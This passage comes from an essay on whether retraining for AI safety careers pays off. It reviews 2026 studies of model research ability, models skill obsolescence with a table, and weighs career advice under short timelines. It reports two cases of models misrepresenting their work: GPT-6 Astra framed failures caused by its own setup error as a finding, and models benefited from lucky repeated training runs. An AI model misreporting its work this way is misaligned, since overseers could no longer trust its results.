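Political science shows a similar pattern. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had models propose studies of American politics, and graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar. The graders preferred the study designs of almost every leading model released in 2026 to Snyder's, but mostly preferred his questions. The human graders didn't agree consistently about which questions were good, so it isn't clear what a model would have to do to beat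 his.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a rather different result. It gave models the research literature up to 2025 and checked how closely their proposals matched what researchers published in 2026. The models did well on broad directions and much worse on concrete approaches. But this measures how well a model predicts what researchers will publish, and a proposal that nobody followed up might still have been good.

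On this evidence, people keep an advantage in deciding which problems matter, at least for now. But this is the part of research taste that newcomers are least likely to have. Someone can learn to design a sound experiment in a year or two, but learning to judge whether a line of research is worth pursuing usually takes much longer.

### How models do at whole pieces of work

Choosing experiments is only part of a job. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and none met its standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Those six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

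In an earlier round of the same project, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models met 65% of the requirements for an employee's work. They may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work, so the result doesn't mean that 65% of a job is automated. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the tested models so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An engineer who has run a test rig would probably have checked the experiment's setup before reporting the failures as a finding.

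Epoch also dropped basic chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Someone whose main skill was making charts would therefore have lost most of their usefulness there, while colleagues who planned projects still had plenty to do.

Another Epoch project suggests that people will be needed to check AI research for a while. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), two models each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they hadn't seen. The better attempt achieved only 15% of the paper's improvement, after an adjustment for how slowly it trained. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical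 runs averages about 1.5 points above the true value, so a useless technique can look like an improvement.

Engineers in other industries know that measurements vary, so before comparing two pumps, a careful engineer measures the same pump several times to see how much the readings differ. The strongest human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study did the equivalent in their first experiment and later ignored any improvement smaller than the variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment in this way. The habit is useful now, as is the ability to judge what a formal proof leaves out, but it would be easy to train a model to repeat its measurements, so the habit may not protect anyone's job for long.

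### A model of how long a skill lasts

A little arithmetic shows how much the length of retraining matters. Suppose a skill has a constant yearly rate *r* of becoming obsolete. The chance that it still matters after *t* years is:

chance = e^(−*rt*)

Here e is about 2.718. A rate of 30% a year means roughly a 2.5% chance each month that AI takes over the skill, if it hasn't already. The 30% rate is an assumption, so the table also gives a lower and a higher rate.

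| Yearly rate | After six months | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 30% | 86% | 55% | 22% |
| 60% | 74% | 30% | 5% |

At 30%, six months of preparation is fairly safe, but a five-year PhD done only to learn that one skill is unlikely to be worthwhile. At 10%, even the PhD will probably be worthwhile.

Nobody has measured how quickly research skills become obsolete, but forecasts of AI progress give some idea. Ryan Kidd of MATS told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that the forecasting site Metaculus put the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at around mid-2033, with about a 20% chance by 2028. A constant chance of about 9% a year roughly fits both figures. AGI would presumably make most research skills obsolete at once, and many will become obsolete sooner, so the yearly chance for a skill like writing experiment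 code should be well above 9%.

Newer evidence suggests a faster rate. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. A median about two years away implies a rate of about one-third per year. They call the new date a naive extrapolation because it assumes that efficiency at huge companies will grow as fast as it did on their small tasks.

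Fast automation doesn't always favour short training. Suppose six months of study would make Helen useful, and two years would make her twice as useful. At a constant rate, a skill that still matters when she finishes will last another 1/*r* years on average, which is 3.3 years at 30%. The expected value of each plan, in years of work at the six-month standard, is:

- Six months of study: 0.86 × 3.3 ≈ 2.9
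- Two years of study: 0.55 × 3.3 × 2 ≈ 3.7

The longer course is better if the rate is below about 46%. At 60%, the shorter course is better, with a result of about 1.2 compared with 1.0 for the longer one. Helen's decision therefore depends as much on what the extra 18 months would add as on how fast AI improves. If no employer would hire her after six months, the shorter course is worth nothing, whatever the rate.

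The model's main weakness is that it treats a skill as either useful or useless, with the same risk of becoming useless every month. In practice, a new AI model may automate half of a skill in one week and leave the rest unaffected for years. The rates also differ between skills, so Helen shouldn't use the figure for programming to estimate the rate for running a department.

### What could make retraining worthwhile

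AI can shorten retraining as well as make it obsolete. Daniel Ziegler spent much of his six weeks of study in 2018 finding faults in his own code, and a model can now help a newcomer do that. At a 30% rate of obsolescence, cutting Helen's study from two years to one would raise the chance that her skill still matters from 55% to 74%. But better models also speed up automation. If they halve the study time and double the rate of obsolescence, the chance falls back to 55%. A student who lets an agent write everything may also become the junior engineer who can't tell when the code is bad.

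Some work may last longer because it doesn't take place on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs. A government that wants to verify an AI agreement may need someone to visit a data centre and check its chips against a list. People also have to negotiate access, and someone has to sign off on a model's release and answer for it if people get hurt. Helen has inspected equipment and signed off plants, so she already has some of the experience these jobs require.

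The argument for these jobs is plausible but untested. Mollick sets such work aside without measuring how well AI does it. Demand for people who take responsibility could also be small, because one person can sign off on the work of a hundred AI agents, though that approval won't protect anyone unless the person understands what the agents did.

Kidd suggests another reason to start research that might take decades. If AI systems eventually do much of the work, they could complete those decades of research in a short period, and would have more to build on if people had already made some progress. A newcomer's results could therefore stay useful for longer than the newcomer's skills. This depends on AI systems being trustworthy enough to take over alignment research, and Kidd acknowledges that a strong camp thinks any system capable of the work would already be dangerous.

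### Career advice under short timelines

People who expect powerful AI soon give different advice about training. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS works somewhat like an index fund, supporting many kinds of research in case AI arrives early or late. Its central estimate for that arrival is 2033, but it gives extra weight to earlier dates because an early arrival would leave less time to prepare and might be more dangerous. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, prefers to prepare for short timelines and be glad of any extra time.

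MATS Research puts more emphasis on lasting skills. It wants programmes to develop people who can work increasingly independently and eventually mentor others. They should also know enough about forecasting and the economics of computing to judge which dangers are plausible. That takes longer than learning to run experiments. 80,000 Hours likewise accepts that some engineers need several years to prepare, while *Stop Applying And Get To Work* recommends starting useful work straight away.

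Kidd's approach is sensible for MATS, which can support some fellows whose work becomes useful by 2028 and others whose work becomes useful much later. Helen has only one career, so Labenz's rule suits her better. If she prepares for 2028 and AI develops slowly, she can keep studying while she works. If she starts a five-year PhD and automated researchers overtake her in the second year, she can't get the time or the lost salary back.

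A 22-year-old has less to lose from a PhD and more years in which to use it. If AI develops slowly, the field will need people with deep training in the 2030s, so it would be unwise for every student to drop out to look for a job. Short timelines most favour people who already have a skill the field needs and lack only the context. Helen could learn enough to analyse the hazards of a model release in months, but she might need years to become a good research engineer.

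She could also divide her retraining into steps that are useful even if she stops there. By the summer of 2027 she might publish a hazard analysis of one company's release process and send it to the people who run that process. Their response would help her decide whether to spend the next six months on similar work or on machine learning. By then she would also know which parts of the analysis a new model could do for her.
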